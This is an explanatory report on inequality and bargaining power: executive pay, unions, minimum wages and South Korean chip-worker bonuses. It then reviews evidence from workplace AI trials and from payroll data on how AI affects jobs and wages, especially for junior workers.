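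Evidence on chief executives' pay is more direct. In the United States, "pay for luck", which rewards executives for profits from an industry-wide boom rather than their own actions, was more common when top tax rates were low. In international data, chief executives earned less where top tax rates were higher, even in firms with similar characteristics and performance. Piketty and colleagues found that this link was stronger in poorly governed firms, where chief executives have more influence over the board.

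They also worked out what bargaining would mean for tax policy. Leaving out tax avoidance, the top rate that raises the most for everyone else is:

(1 + a × b) / (1 + a × e)

Here a measures how quickly top earners become rarer as income rises (about 1.5 in the United States), e is the percentage by which top incomes rise when earners keep 1 percent more of each dollar, and b is the part of e that comes from bargaining. If e is 0.5 and none of it comes from bargaining, the best rate is 57 percent. If bargaining accounts for 0.3 of the 0.5, the best rate is 83 percent.

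Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier gave the main rival explanation in 2008. In their model, companies compete for a limited supply of managerial talent, and a slightly better manager is worth more to a larger company. Pay is proportional to:

(size of a typical large firm)^(2/3) × (size of the executive's own firm)^(1/3)

If one company grows sixfold while the others stay the same size, its chief executive's pay rises about 80 percent. If all of them grow sixfold, pay rises sixfold, because every company can afford to bid more. Between 1980 and 2003, American chief executives' pay and the market value of large companies both rose about sixfold. The differences in talent can be so small that Gabaix and Landier estimate replacing the 250th-best chief executive with the best would raise a company's value by only 0.016 percent, but that is $16 million for a company worth $100 billion.

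Pay in the postwar decades doesn't fit well with the theory that executives earn more as companies grow because companies compete for talent. Carola Frydman and Raven Saks collected data on executives' pay back to 1936 and found that it hardly rose from the late 1940s to the mid-1970s, although large companies grew a great deal. High taxes or a dislike of conspicuous salaries could explain this. Executives are also paid more when their companies profit from luck, such as an oil boom. This is weaker evidence of bargaining power than it seems, because the boom also raises what rival oil companies will offer a good manager. But competition for talent doesn't easily explain why pay rises more with luck when taxes are low. Company size probably determines much of the scale of executive pay, and bargaining affects how much of it an executive can get.

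### Unions

US government surveys have good data on union membership only from 1973 onward, after most of the decline in inequality was over. *Unions and Inequality Over the Twentieth Century* (Farber, Herbst and colleagues, 2021) extends the record back to 1936 with about 980,000 survey responses, mostly from Gallup polls. Union households earned roughly 11 to 22 percent more than similar households, and this premium stayed fairly steady while the membership changed enormously. When unions were at their largest, in mid-century, their members were much less educated and less often white than other Americans, so the raise went mostly to people who would otherwise have been near the bottom of the income distribution.

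Farber and colleagues concluded that unions explain a significant share of the fall in inequality between the mid-1930s and the late 1940s. Because unions might have grown simply where low-paid workers were already doing well, the researchers used two government decisions that increased membership for reasons unrelated to how equal a place already was. A 1935 law protected the right to organize, and during the Second World War a federal board made many employers with war contracts accept that union members would stay members.

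But war contracts also brought factory jobs, which could have raised low pay without unions. The effect on inequality was larger than union members' raises alone would produce, and the researchers couldn't determine why, according to the Las Vegas Sun. Non-union employers may have raised pay to keep unions out, or union contracts may have changed what people considered a decent wage.

Later unions achieved much less. John DiNardo and David Lee compared American workplaces where a union barely won its recognition vote between 1984 and 1999 with those where it barely lost, and found almost no effect on wages. Their method is better than the historical one at isolating a single cause, but their result applies to closely divided workplaces in a period when employers could often refuse a first contract without much penalty. Their finding is consistent with the earlier result and shows that the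 legal right to bargain does little for workers who can't credibly strike.

### The 1966 extension of the minimum wage

A minimum wage can raise pay without workers having to organize. In 1966 Congress extended the federal minimum wage to farms, restaurants, nursing homes and other services, which employed nearly a third of Black workers. *Minimum Wages and Racial Inequality* (Ellora Derenoncourt and Claire Montialoux, 2021) compares these industries with ones the law had covered since 1938. Earnings rose sharply in the newly covered industries, nearly twice as much for Black workers as for white workers. Black workers there had earned about 22 percent less than white workers with similar characteristics, and this gap disappeared after the change. The extension explains more than a fifth of the narrowing of the racial earnings gap in those years.

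They found no overall loss of jobs. The simplest theory predicts that a minimum wage reduces employment, but it need not do so if employers have power over wages. Suppose a nursing home has ten aides at $1.00 an hour, and an eleventh would come only for $1.10. If the home must then pay everyone $1.10, the eleventh aide adds $2.10 an hour to the wage bill, so it will not hire an aide whose work is worth $1.50 an hour. With a legal minimum of $1.20, the ten aides already cost $12.00 an hour and the eleventh adds only $1.20, so the home hires one more person at higher pay.

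Martha Bailey, John DiNardo and Bryan Stuart studied the same law by comparing places where it raised wages by different amounts. They also found large wage gains and only a modest fall in total employment, but some evidence of larger job losses among Black men. The two studies differ on this last point, which matters most for racial inequality. Both cover the late 1960s, when unemployment was below 4 percent and new civil rights laws were opening jobs to Black workers, so a similar increase in a weak labor market could lead to larger job losses. Neither study can show how much of the raise came out of profits and how much came from higher prices.

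### Sharing the profits of AI chips in South Korea

Workers at South Korea's two big makers of memory chips, SK hynix and Samsung Electronics, have bargained directly over profits from the AI boom. In 2025 SK hynix agreed to put 10 percent of its operating profit into a staff bonus pool for ten years. *SK hynix labor, management reach tentative agreement for 2026 wages* (Nam, 2026) reports that the company expected a profit of 250 trillion won in 2026. The pool would then be 25 trillion won, or roughly 700 million won (about half a million dollars) for each of about 35,000 employees.

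SK hynix promised to pay the bonus in cash, but a year later it asked to pay 60 percent in its own shares. Nam (2026) reports in *SK hynix unions agree to receive half of bonuses in cash* that two production workers' unions voted this down and in September 2026 approved an even split between cash and shares, with 57 percent in favor. The company may also defer up to 3 percent of wages in a year when it makes a loss. Some employees founded a new union in protest, and shareholders sued the chief executive, arguing that bonuses tied to operating profit need shareholder approval.

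Samsung's largest union wanted 15 percent of operating profit for bonuses and threatened an 18-day strike by about 48,000 members. *Samsung shares soar as strike averted* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the government mediated a deal in May 2026 under which Samsung will set aside about 10.5 percent of its chip division's profit. Samsung will pay the bonuses in shares, and only in years when the division earns more than 200 trillion won until 2028, or 100 trillion won from 2029 to 2035. Until 2028, staff would therefore lose a pool of about 21 trillion won if profit fell just short of the threshold. Samsung's share price rose nearly 8 percent on the news, so investors evidently feared the strike more than the bonuses.

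Samsung's bonuses depend heavily on the division a person works in. A memory chip worker with a base salary of 80 million won can expect about 626 million won for 2026. Staff in the division that makes phones, televisions and appliances got a one-time payment of 6 million, according to the Korean-language *We did not bargain on the premise of a strike* (Kwon, 2026). A member of parliament pointed out that the chip division had lost about 15 trillion won in 2023 and suggested that the other division's profits had supported it. Employees of subcontractors got nothing from the deal, and the union's leader said he would think about their contribution in the 2027 talks. In December a smaller Samsung union voted to reject the bonus agreement and prepare legal action. The largest union considers the deal valid, according to the Korean-language *Samsung union refuses to ratify bonus* (Park, 2026).

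Other Korean unions in electronics, car making and heavy industry soon made similar demands. *Samsung's $516,400 bonus fuels labour disputes across South Korea* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes demands for job protection against AI alongside them. The labor ministry responded with guidelines in September 2026. They treat bonuses in general as a proper subject for bargaining, but not a demand for a fixed percentage of profit, because a company also needs its profits for investment, research and shareholders. A union can't strike over a company's decision to adopt AI either, though it can bargain once the company has concrete plans to cut jobs as a result. Existing agreements remain valid. Unions called the guidelines an unconstitutional limit on their rights, and employers called them too generous (Park, 2026, *Labor and business both 'dissatisfied'*, in Korean). The labor minister said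 that Samsung's planned strike could have been illegal under the guidelines (Lim, 2026, *Samsung's profit-sharing strike could have been illegal under new guidance*).

These workers gained so much because memory chips are scarce and a strike would have stopped production at the most profitable moment in the industry's history. Most people whose work AI may replace have no such leverage. If translators went on strike, for example, their clients would have more reason to try translation software.

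### Contract clauses on automation

Other unions have bargained over how employers may use AI. Hollywood's screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract that bars studios from requiring writers to use AI. Studios also can't treat text written by AI as source material, which would have reduced the writer's credit and fee. The contract set minimum numbers of writers for many television series, which limits how far studios can shrink their writing teams. Actors struck for 118 days that year and won a rule that studios must get their consent, and usually pay them, to create and use digital copies of them.

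Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts struck for three days in October 2024. Their six-year contract raises wages by 62 percent and keeps a ban on fully automated equipment. The ports' customers pay part of the cost through higher shipping prices. In 1960, by contrast, the West Coast dockworkers' union accepted labor-saving machinery, and employers agreed to pay about $5 million a year into a fund for early retirement and guaranteed earnings. The ports became more productive and the existing workers got part of the gain, but there were fewer jobs for the next generation.

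Nobody has a good comparison group for these contracts, so they show what unions won but not what would have happened to pay or jobs without the contracts.

### Norms or power

Bargaining power depends on what each side could do if talks failed, such as strike, quit or hire someone else. A pay norm is a belief about what a fair employer pays. The manager study comes closest to separating power from norms, because the firm's workers, unions and competitors stay the same when the chief executive changes. But the new managers could hold pay down only as far as their workers' alternatives allowed. The best-paid workers, who can usually find another job most easily, had smaller percentage losses and quit more often.

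In other cases, bargaining power and pay norms are hard to separate. A union contract gives its members power and also sets an example for other employers. Samsung's workers had the power to stop production, but their union said that many voted for the deal because SK hynix had paid bonuses more than three times as large the year before.

South Korea's new guidelines may provide a cleaner test, since they weaken unions' power to demand a percentage of profit without changing what people consider a fair bonus. If companies not bound by existing deals still offer around 10 percent of profit in the next few years, the norm explains much of the size of these bonuses. Nam (2026), in *Profit-linked bonuses at Samsung, SK unlikely to spread across Korean biz*, expects the practice to stay limited to the two chipmakers.

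## Workplace experiments with AI tools

South Korea's chip workers bargained over profits from making AI hardware, but far more people will use AI as a tool in their own jobs. Most trials of these tools found they helped the weakest workers most. But the trials measure what workers produce, which is easier to observe than whether they are paid more for it.

### Catching up with better colleagues

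Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2024), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 customer-support agents at a large software company and its subcontractors. An assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, monitored each chat and suggested replies, which the agent could edit or ignore. The company introduced it in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those who did not yet have it. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more issues per hour on average. The gain was about 30 percent for newer and less skilled agents and close to zero for the most skilled, whose conversations got slightly worse. Agents with the assistant and two months' experience did as well as unassisted agents with more than six months' experience.

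A staged rollout is weaker evidence than a lottery, because managers may give the tool first to the teams they expect to benefit. But randomized trials of other kinds of work found the same pattern. In an experiment Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang published in 2023, 444 college-educated professionals did writing tasks such as press releases, some of them with ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT worked faster and wrote better, and the weaker writers improved most. The same happened with consultants at Boston Consulting Group and with software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Time savings from AI note-taking also go mostly to doctors who were slow at paperwork, according to the review *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026).

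Trials inside one firm compare people whom the firm has already selected for the same job, so they reveal little about the productivity gap between graduates and everyone else. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to study that gap in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* They recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina and sent each an email from a fictional boss about a problem at a cafeteria, a food delivery service or an appliance store. Participants had to study a short report, diagnose the problem and reply with a solution. A randomly chosen group could use an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

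Without AI, people who had completed more than half of a college or technical course scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than people with less education. (About two thirds of people usually score within one standard deviation of the average.) With AI, both groups did much better, and the gap shrank by about three quarters, to 0.139.

An AI model graded the answers and might have favored AI-written prose. But two economics students graded a tenth of the answers without knowing who had used AI, and their scores were similar to the model's. About 13 percent of the people who were supposed to work without AI seem to have used it anyway, so the estimated gains are probably a little low.

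Everyone then answered questions about the same business problem without AI. Less educated participants who had used the assistant earlier did slightly better than those who had not, but they still scored 0.2 standard deviations below the more educated participants who had used it. Customer-support agents also kept some of their gains when their AI assistant was temporarily out of service. These are small signs of learning, but most of the catching up in the Argentine experiment depended on access to the tool.

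### When AI widens the gap

The AI adviser tested in *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* had the opposite effect. Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave some of 640 small-business owners in Kenya a GPT-4 assistant over WhatsApp for five months and the others an ordinary business guide. On average, the assistant made no detectable difference to revenue or profit. But it made struggling businesses do nearly 10 percent worse, while successful ones may have gained more than 15 percent. Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, so the difference seems to come from which advice they followed. A shop owner has to judge whether a plausible suggestion suits the shop, while a support agent mostly needs the answer to a customer's question.

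*Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2025) lists ten experiments, seven of which found that AI narrowed gaps between workers. The other three, which covered investment analysis, competitive debating and the Kenyan businesses, found wider gaps. A doctoral student's much-cited paper also reported a wider gap, with AI nearly doubling the output of a company's best materials scientists and barely helping the weakest, but MIT disowned the paper in May 2025 and it no longer counts as evidence.

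Benzell and Myers explain the mixed results by treating a job as a combination of skills, of which AI may supply only some. Suppose a job requires writing and judgment, and a worker's output is the square root of the product of the two skills. The stronger worker has a skill of 4 in both, and the weaker worker has a skill of 1 in both. AI can do only the writing, and people use it only if it writes better than they do.

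| AI's writing skill | Weaker worker's output | Stronger worker's output | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 9 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 16 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

At first, AI helps only the weaker worker, so the gap in output between the two shrinks. Once AI writes better than both of them, output depends on judgment, and each improvement in AI adds more to the stronger worker's output. The absolute gap ends up larger than it was at the start, but the weaker worker now produces half as much as the stronger one, up from a quarter. If AI took over judgment as well, the two would produce the same amount because neither one's skill would matter.

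This is a reason not to extrapolate from the early trials, since the same experiment could find that the gap narrows with one model and widens with a better one.

### Agents that do whole tasks

The assistants in these trials answered questions or suggested text. AI agents carry out longer tasks, such as writing, running and correcting a program, with only occasional instructions. The evidence so far suggests that agents narrow the gap between workers in producing a first result but leave a gap in understanding and checking it.

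*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) studied 59 computer science students at two US colleges as they did programming tasks with coding agents or chatbots. Agents masked differences in the students' prior skill and gave them useful code at the start. But students who used agents understood the code less well, which made it harder to extend. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had already found a similar drawback to AI assistance in a study of 52 software engineers learning an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI scored 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those who did not.

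Records of everyday use show a similar pattern. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzes about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. People who appeared to be novices at the task reached a verified success, such as code that passed its tests, in 15 percent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 percent for people at intermediate level or above. Working in software mattered much less. Among sessions that produced code, 34 percent succeeded for people in software jobs and 29 percent for everyone else. The agent seems to compensate more for a lack of programming skill than for a poor understanding of the problem.

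Everybody in those data used the agent, so the data can't show whether novices would have been further behind without it. An AI model also judged both the user's expertise and the session's success from the same transcript, which could make the link between the two look stronger than it is.

Some of the novices' extra output may also take up their colleagues' time. *Novice Developers Produce Larger Review Overhead for Project Maintainers while Vibe Coding* (Asdaque, Haider and colleagues, 2026) examines 22,953 proposed code changes by people who program with AI agents. The less experienced developers concentrated on generating more code and left more of the checking to reviewers. A firm that counted only finished code would overestimate how far its juniors had caught up.

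Researchers are finding it harder to run trials with agents because people no longer want to work without them. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, found that AI made experienced programmers 19 percent slower on their own projects in early 2025. It began a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025 (METR 2026). Ten programmers from the first experiment took 18 percent less time with AI, and 47 new recruits took 4 percent less, but neither difference was statistically significant. METR believes the true gain is larger because 30 to 50 percent of the programmers said they had kept tasks out of the experiment that they did not want to do without AI.

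The early slowdown fitted the idea that AI does little for experts. The newer results suggest that experts benefit too once the tools are good enough, as Benzell and Myers's model implies. The large trials that found a narrowing gap between workers used models well behind the best ones of late 2026, so the limits of those models may explain part of the narrowing.

### Why pay may not follow output

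In the Argentine experiment, participants could win up to about $18 in gift cards. Partly for fairness, Cruces and his co-authors ranked each person only against people with the same level of education and the same access to AI, and gave the top third of each group the full prize. AI nearly closed the gap in output between education levels, but because of this rule, every group's average prize stayed the same. Employers also choose how to turn output into pay, though they have to compete for workers.

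*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial in August 2024 on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. In the trial, 302 customer-service workers supervised an AI agent that handled routine chats, taking over when it failed, while 345 others handled every chat themselves. Chats became shorter, and customers rated the routine ones much lower, but service on the other chats improved because supervisors had more attention for them. The workers were freelancers paid by the chat, and under Alibaba's fairly generous rule, they were paid for routine chats whether they or the agent did the work. They could therefore earn more per hour if enough customers were waiting. But the trial did not guarantee that Alibaba would keep its rates the same once every worker had the agent.

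Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages or on how many people the software company hired. If its customers raise the same number of issues as before, 87 agents with the assistant can do the work of 100. If the company shared the saving with its staff the way American firms shared the profits from valuable patents, the better-paid half would get most of the staff's share, and the novices who produce most of the extra output would get little.

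The best agents may also have a grievance. The economist Andrew Leigh (2026) notes in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* that the assistant learned from past conversations, including theirs. It passes their methods on to newcomers but does almost nothing for the best agents' own output.

A tool that makes a job easier can lower its pay even if the employer is not trying to hold wages down. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, treat a job as a bundle of tasks and assume that each worker must be able to do every task that has not been automated. The hardest remaining task therefore determines who qualifies. If machines take over the hardest task, more people qualify, so pay falls and employment rises. If they take over the easy tasks, fewer people qualify for the remaining work, so pay rises and employment falls.

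Computers took over routine work from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Accounting clerks lost mostly basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving, while inventory clerks lost the tasks that needed training and kept the counting and stocking.

| United States | Hourly pay after inflation, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | $13.07 | $18.17 | 1.62 million | 1.11 million |
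| Inventory clerks | $14.30 | $12.43 | 0.54 million | 1.48 million |

Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They ranked tasks by expertise, based on how rare and specialized the words in the task descriptions were. Growing demand could explain why there are more inventory clerks, but on its own it should also have raised their pay. Accounting clerks are a less clear case, because Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of these clerks might have fallen because companies needed only so much bookkeeping.

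These data end before generative AI, but the Argentine result is the kind of change the model describes. If people without degrees can do a task almost as well as graduates when both have AI, employers have less reason to require a degree. In *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), Autor and Thompson expect an influx of newly qualified workers to lower wages in such jobs, even though the work has become more productive. Newcomers could still earn more than in their old jobs, so the pay gap might narrow partly because they gained and partly because others lost.

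A workplace trial can't detect how AI changes a job's tasks, workforce and prices, because these stay roughly the same while it runs. A copywriter who can write twice as many press releases earns more only if the price doesn't halve once every copywriter has the same tool. In book publishing, where anyone can now use AI, Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel found that new releases tripled between 2022 and 2025 while average quality fell, mainly because of books by new authors. They estimated that readers could eventually gain a lot from the wider choice. Authors, however, must compete with many more titles.

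Trials give people the tool and often teach them to use it. When Alibaba offered an assistant to recently hired support agents, the usage rate was 39 percent among the weakest fifth and 18 percent among the strongest fifth, according to *Generative AI in Action* (2026). Outside trials, better-off workers tend to use AI more. Alex Imas's regularly updated review, *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, cites a survey in which managers used AI at nearly twice the rate of front-line workers, and data showing that use is concentrated among middle- and higher-paid office staff. Imas suspects that AI could therefore widen gaps across the economy even though it usually narrows them in trials.

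## Employment and wage data since AI came into use

Unlike workplace trials, payroll and tax records show whom employers hire and what they pay. The records cover millions of people, and the newest extend more than three years past OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. But AI use wasn't assigned to these workers at random, so researchers have to find a comparison group in the records.

### Comparing more and less exposed jobs

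Most studies score occupations by their exposure to AI, then compare how employment or pay changed in more and less exposed occupations after late 2022, a method called difference-in-differences. The difference between the two changes measures the effect of AI only if employment or pay would have followed the same trend in both groups without AI.

Tyna Eloundou and colleagues produced the most common score. They rated whether a language model could at least halve the time needed for each task in O*NET, a US government database of what each occupation involves. Software developers and management consultants score near the top, while electricians and janitors score near the bottom. The Anthropic Economic Index instead counts the tasks people actually bring to Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

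The best-known study of this kind, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American firms. It follows the same firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month, from January 2021 to June 2026. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10 percent in the other three fifths. The exposed jobs therefore had 19 percent fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the others, compared with 15 percent fewer in July 2025. Older workers in exposed jobs show no comparable gap.

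The 19 percent shortfall can reflect young people taking different jobs as well as losing them. Suppose two kinds of work employ 100 young people each, and ten who would have entered the exposed kind take the other kind instead. The groups now number 90 and 110, a shortfall of 18 percent, though nobody is out of work. The ADP figures fall somewhere between that case and pure job loss. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at these firms fell about 2 percent, while employment in every older group grew, by as much as 11 percent for people aged 35 to 40.

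Young workers' employment fell because employers hired fewer of them rather than letting more go. Departures fell at least as much in the jobs most exposed to AI as in the least exposed, though a study of unemployment claims in California did find some signs of more layoffs among exposed graduates. The decline in employment was steepest in occupations where people mostly use Claude to do a task for them. Where they mostly use it as a helper, young workers' employment held up, and employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors suggest that AI replaces what people learn from textbooks and complements what they learn on the job.

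### What else changed around 2022

Researchers can't attribute the whole gap to AI until they rule out other events that affected the same jobs at the same time. The table shows Brynjolfsson and colleagues' estimates, adjusted for several such events, of the difference in employment growth between the most and least AI-exposed fifths of occupations for workers aged 22 to 25.

| Adjustment | Gap, November 2022 to June 2026 |
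|---|---|
| None | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| Remote work | −15 points |
| Share of college graduates in the occupation | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points (not statistically different from zero) |

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Higher rates usually slow hiring, but they slow it most in work with little exposure to AI, such as construction. The adjustment for interest rates is based on how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020, mainly in goods-producing industries, so it may understate how much high rates affected software firms and other office employers.

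Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and were cutting back by 2022. Leaving out computer occupations barely changes the result, and leaving out technology firms makes it only slightly smaller. But many kinds of exposed occupations boomed in the pandemic. By mid-2020, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations had risen about 13 points relative to the least exposed. Their relative employment has since fallen about 30 points, of which roughly 13 reversed the boom. That reversal was complete by November 2022, so a simple return to normal should have ended then.

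The effect of education is much harder to separate from that of AI, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 percent graduates. If the pandemic damaged students' schooling and made new graduates less attractive to employers, adjusting for education removes a confounder, and the gap is about 9 points. If AI replaces the knowledge that colleges teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect, and the 18-point gap without it is closer to the truth.

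The ADP sample has too many large firms and too many people in exposed jobs to be typical of the country. For 2022 to 2024, the Census Bureau's American Community Survey shows a gap of about 2 points between the most and least exposed young workers, compared with 13 in the ADP records. The two sources give similar gaps for professional, information and financial services (21 and 23 points) and differ most for education, health and public administration. A revision to the survey's population weights may explain part of the difference. The gap is probably real in offices and smaller across the whole economy than the ADP figures suggest.

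### Remote work

Remote work is the most serious competing explanation, because it spread through much the same occupations. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between exposure to AI and exposure to remote work, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Beginners learn from the people around them, and managers find it harder to supervise them at a distance. A firm whose staff work from home may therefore prefer to hire people who already know the job.

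Lambert and Schindler assembled data on 243 million new hires from online résumés and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Fortune (2026) reports that the share of hires going to junior workers fell 8 to 11 points below its 2019 level in all four countries. Analyzed separately, exposure to AI and exposure to remote work each predict a fall of about the same size. When both are analyzed together, the effect of remote work remains, but the effect of AI shrinks sharply, often becoming indistinguishable from zero. Firms and regions that advertised more remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 also later shifted their hiring toward experienced workers.

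In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the economist David Deming points out that the relative decline in junior hiring started in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT. This timing supports remote work as an explanation, but he doesn't treat remote work and AI as mutually exclusive, since remote work may have broken junior jobs into separate written tasks that software could later take over.

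Brynjolfsson and his co-authors repeated this analysis on their payroll records as closely as they could, and exposure to AI still predicted a fall in junior hiring. They suspect the results differ because the data do. Lambert and Schindler classify juniors by position and work history, while the payroll study uses age. The remote-work score measures what employers do, by counting advertisements that offer remote or hybrid work, whereas the AI score predicts what a model could do. When two measures are this closely correlated, a regression tends to attribute the effect to the more accurate one. Lambert and Schindler simulated random errors in the AI score and found that the errors would have to be implausibly large to produce their result, but the score's actual errors may not be random.

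Lambert and Schindler don't claim to rule out strong effects of AI. Their data stop in 2025 and concern only how employers choose between junior and senior workers.

### Exposure and actual use

Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin, David Deming and Tyler Schumacher surveyed nearly 14,000 American workers about the tasks they use AI for. Occupations' AI exposure scores explained only about half of the variation in use, according to Lichtenberg's *The betrayal behind the data-center backlash* (2026). Medical secretaries, for example, score 61 percent, which suggests heavy use, but only 16.8 percent use AI because privacy rules and the consequences of mistakes make them cautious. Laundry workers use it about twice as much as predicted.

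Estimates of AI's effect on employment can depend on which score is used to measure occupations' exposure to AI. *AI and employment in Australia* (2026), a report by Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, found that employment grew 5.6 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations between November 2022 and February 2026, compared with 9.5 percent in the least exposed fifth. Many of the exposed jobs, such as filing clerk and telemarketer, were already in decline. After allowing for earlier trends, the department estimated that an occupation with exposure one standard deviation above average had about 2 percent fewer workers than it would otherwise have had. That estimate was no longer statistically significant when the department used either of two other exposure scores.

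In Australia, employment of people aged 20 to 24 grew slightly faster than employment of older people after ChatGPT's release, and the share of young graduates in degree-level jobs rose. Lambert and Schindler's résumé data nevertheless show a large fall in junior hiring there, so people with online résumés may not be representative of young workers in general.

Denmark has the best evidence on which employers adopted AI. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, covering 11 exposed occupations such as accounting, journalism, teaching and software development. They linked the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours. Employment of young workers in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others. For workers of all ages, the estimates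 rule out effects on earnings or hours larger than 2 percent.

This is strong evidence that chatbots had not yet changed Danish employers' demand for labor, but it has limits. About 40 percent of workers had used chatbots even where the employer did nothing to promote them, so the study compares heavier with lighter adopters. Employers might also have stopped hiring in anticipation of AI, whether or not they had adopted it. The records end in December 2024, before AI agents came into wide use, and the American gap has kept widening since.

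One outcome did change in Denmark, where chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have switched occupation by the end of 2024, though the two groups had switched at similar rates before ChatGPT. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. People often change jobs because the new one pays more, so chatbot use can't account for all of that difference, and there were too few switchers to raise the average user's pay.

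American employers also report adjusting to AI with few layoffs. *AI Is Retraining Workers, Not Replacing Them* (Slok, 2026) cites a New York Fed survey from August 2026 in which 34 percent of service firms using AI were retraining staff and 4 percent reported layoffs. However, the layoff figure leaves out vacancies that firms decide not to fill, which is where the payroll study found the change.

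### Slower raises

Employers who keep their staff may still pay them less than they otherwise would have. Edlich and Slok, economists at the investment firm Apollo Global Management, looked for this effect in government wage data on 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 (*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, 2026). They counted an occupation as highly exposed to AI if it scored at least 0.5 in the Anthropic Economic Index, which roughly means that people use Claude for half of its tasks. Only 11 occupations qualified, with 5.8 million workers. They include computer programmers, customer service representatives and financial analysts (Axios, *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay*, 2026).

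After 2023, real pay in those occupations fell a total of 6.7 percent behind pay in the others. Edlich and Slok put the loss at $28 billion a year and concluded that firms were keeping the gains from AI by holding down wages, without cutting staff. Their data can't really establish that firms didn't cut staff, because the estimated effect on employment is a fall of about 6 percent, with a margin of error from a loss of about 21 percent to a gain of 11 percent.

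They also split occupations into four groups by average pay before 2023. The ranges below follow from the standard errors they report.

| Occupations by average pay | Change in real pay of highly exposed occupations, relative to others | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | −10.7% | −17 to −5 |
| Second quarter | −5.7% | −14 to +3 |
| Third quarter | −4.1% | −9 to 0 |
| Highest quarter | −2.8% | −8 to +3 |

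The losses shrink steadily as pay rises, which would mean that AI widens wage gaps. But the ranges overlap, and with only 11 exposed occupations, there are fewer than three per pay quartile on average, so one unusual occupation could produce much of the pattern. The comparison is also less reliable for the lowest-paid occupations, because restaurants and other employers with low exposure to AI raised pay quickly to attract staff after the pandemic. Edlich and Slok acknowledge that the pandemic's aftermath may have affected their results.

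In the ADP payroll data, base pay followed similar trends in more and less exposed jobs at every age. Among people who stayed with the same firm, real base pay grew more slowly in exposed jobs, but the difference was small compared with the change in hiring. In Denmark, the 11 exposed occupations kept a stable 20 percent share of all earnings, so a general squeeze on their pay seems unlikely. However, Danish employers could differ from American ones, or American wages in a few heavily affected occupations could have fallen behind without changing the average for a fifth of the workforce.

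Starting pay may react sooner than the pay of current employees, since firms rarely cut existing wages. Lichtenberg describes research from IESE Business School on 138 million workers. It found that starting pay at firms exposed to AI fell most for junior roles, fell less for mid-level ones, and held steady or rose for senior ones. The ADP study found no clear link between exposure and the starting pay of young workers.

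### Who uses AI, and where

Usage records show who saves time with AI. Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, estimated the value of that time from five samples of about a million Claude conversations each, taken between January 2025 and February 2026. For each kind of task they multiplied four numbers:

conversations × hours saved per conversation × hourly wage × 52 weeks

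Modifying existing software, for example, accounts for 4.3 percent of conversations. Fan and Nguyen assumed 800 million AI conversations a week worldwide, so 34 million are for this task. At 3.24 hours saved per conversation and $50.89 an hour, the time saved is worth $5.6 billion a week, or $293 billion a year. The total for all tasks in 86 countries, at local wages, is $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4 percent of those countries' GDP.

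Several of the inputs are rough. The 800 million figure comes from outside estimates of Claude's users, a guess that each active user has three conversations a day, and an assumption that Claude has a quarter of the professional market. Other plausible assumptions give totals from $1.6 trillion to $6.1 trillion. Claude estimated the hours saved, and the result measures time rather than output. It is about five times the productivity gain that Acemoglu expected from AI over a decade, yet US productivity statistics show only small effects so far. Either the estimate is too high or most of the saved time has not turned into measured output.

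Rich countries account for 96 percent of the value. The value equals 4.2 percent of GDP in high-income countries, about 0.6 percent in middle-income countries and 0.1 percent in low-income ones. Fan and Nguyen used an index to measure how unevenly time savings are spread across occupations within countries. The index is 0 when each occupation's share of the time saved matches its share of workers, and it approaches 1 when only the best-paid occupations save time. It is 0.49 in the United States, 0.84 in India and 0.98 in Tanzania, where professionals are fewer than 5 percent of workers.

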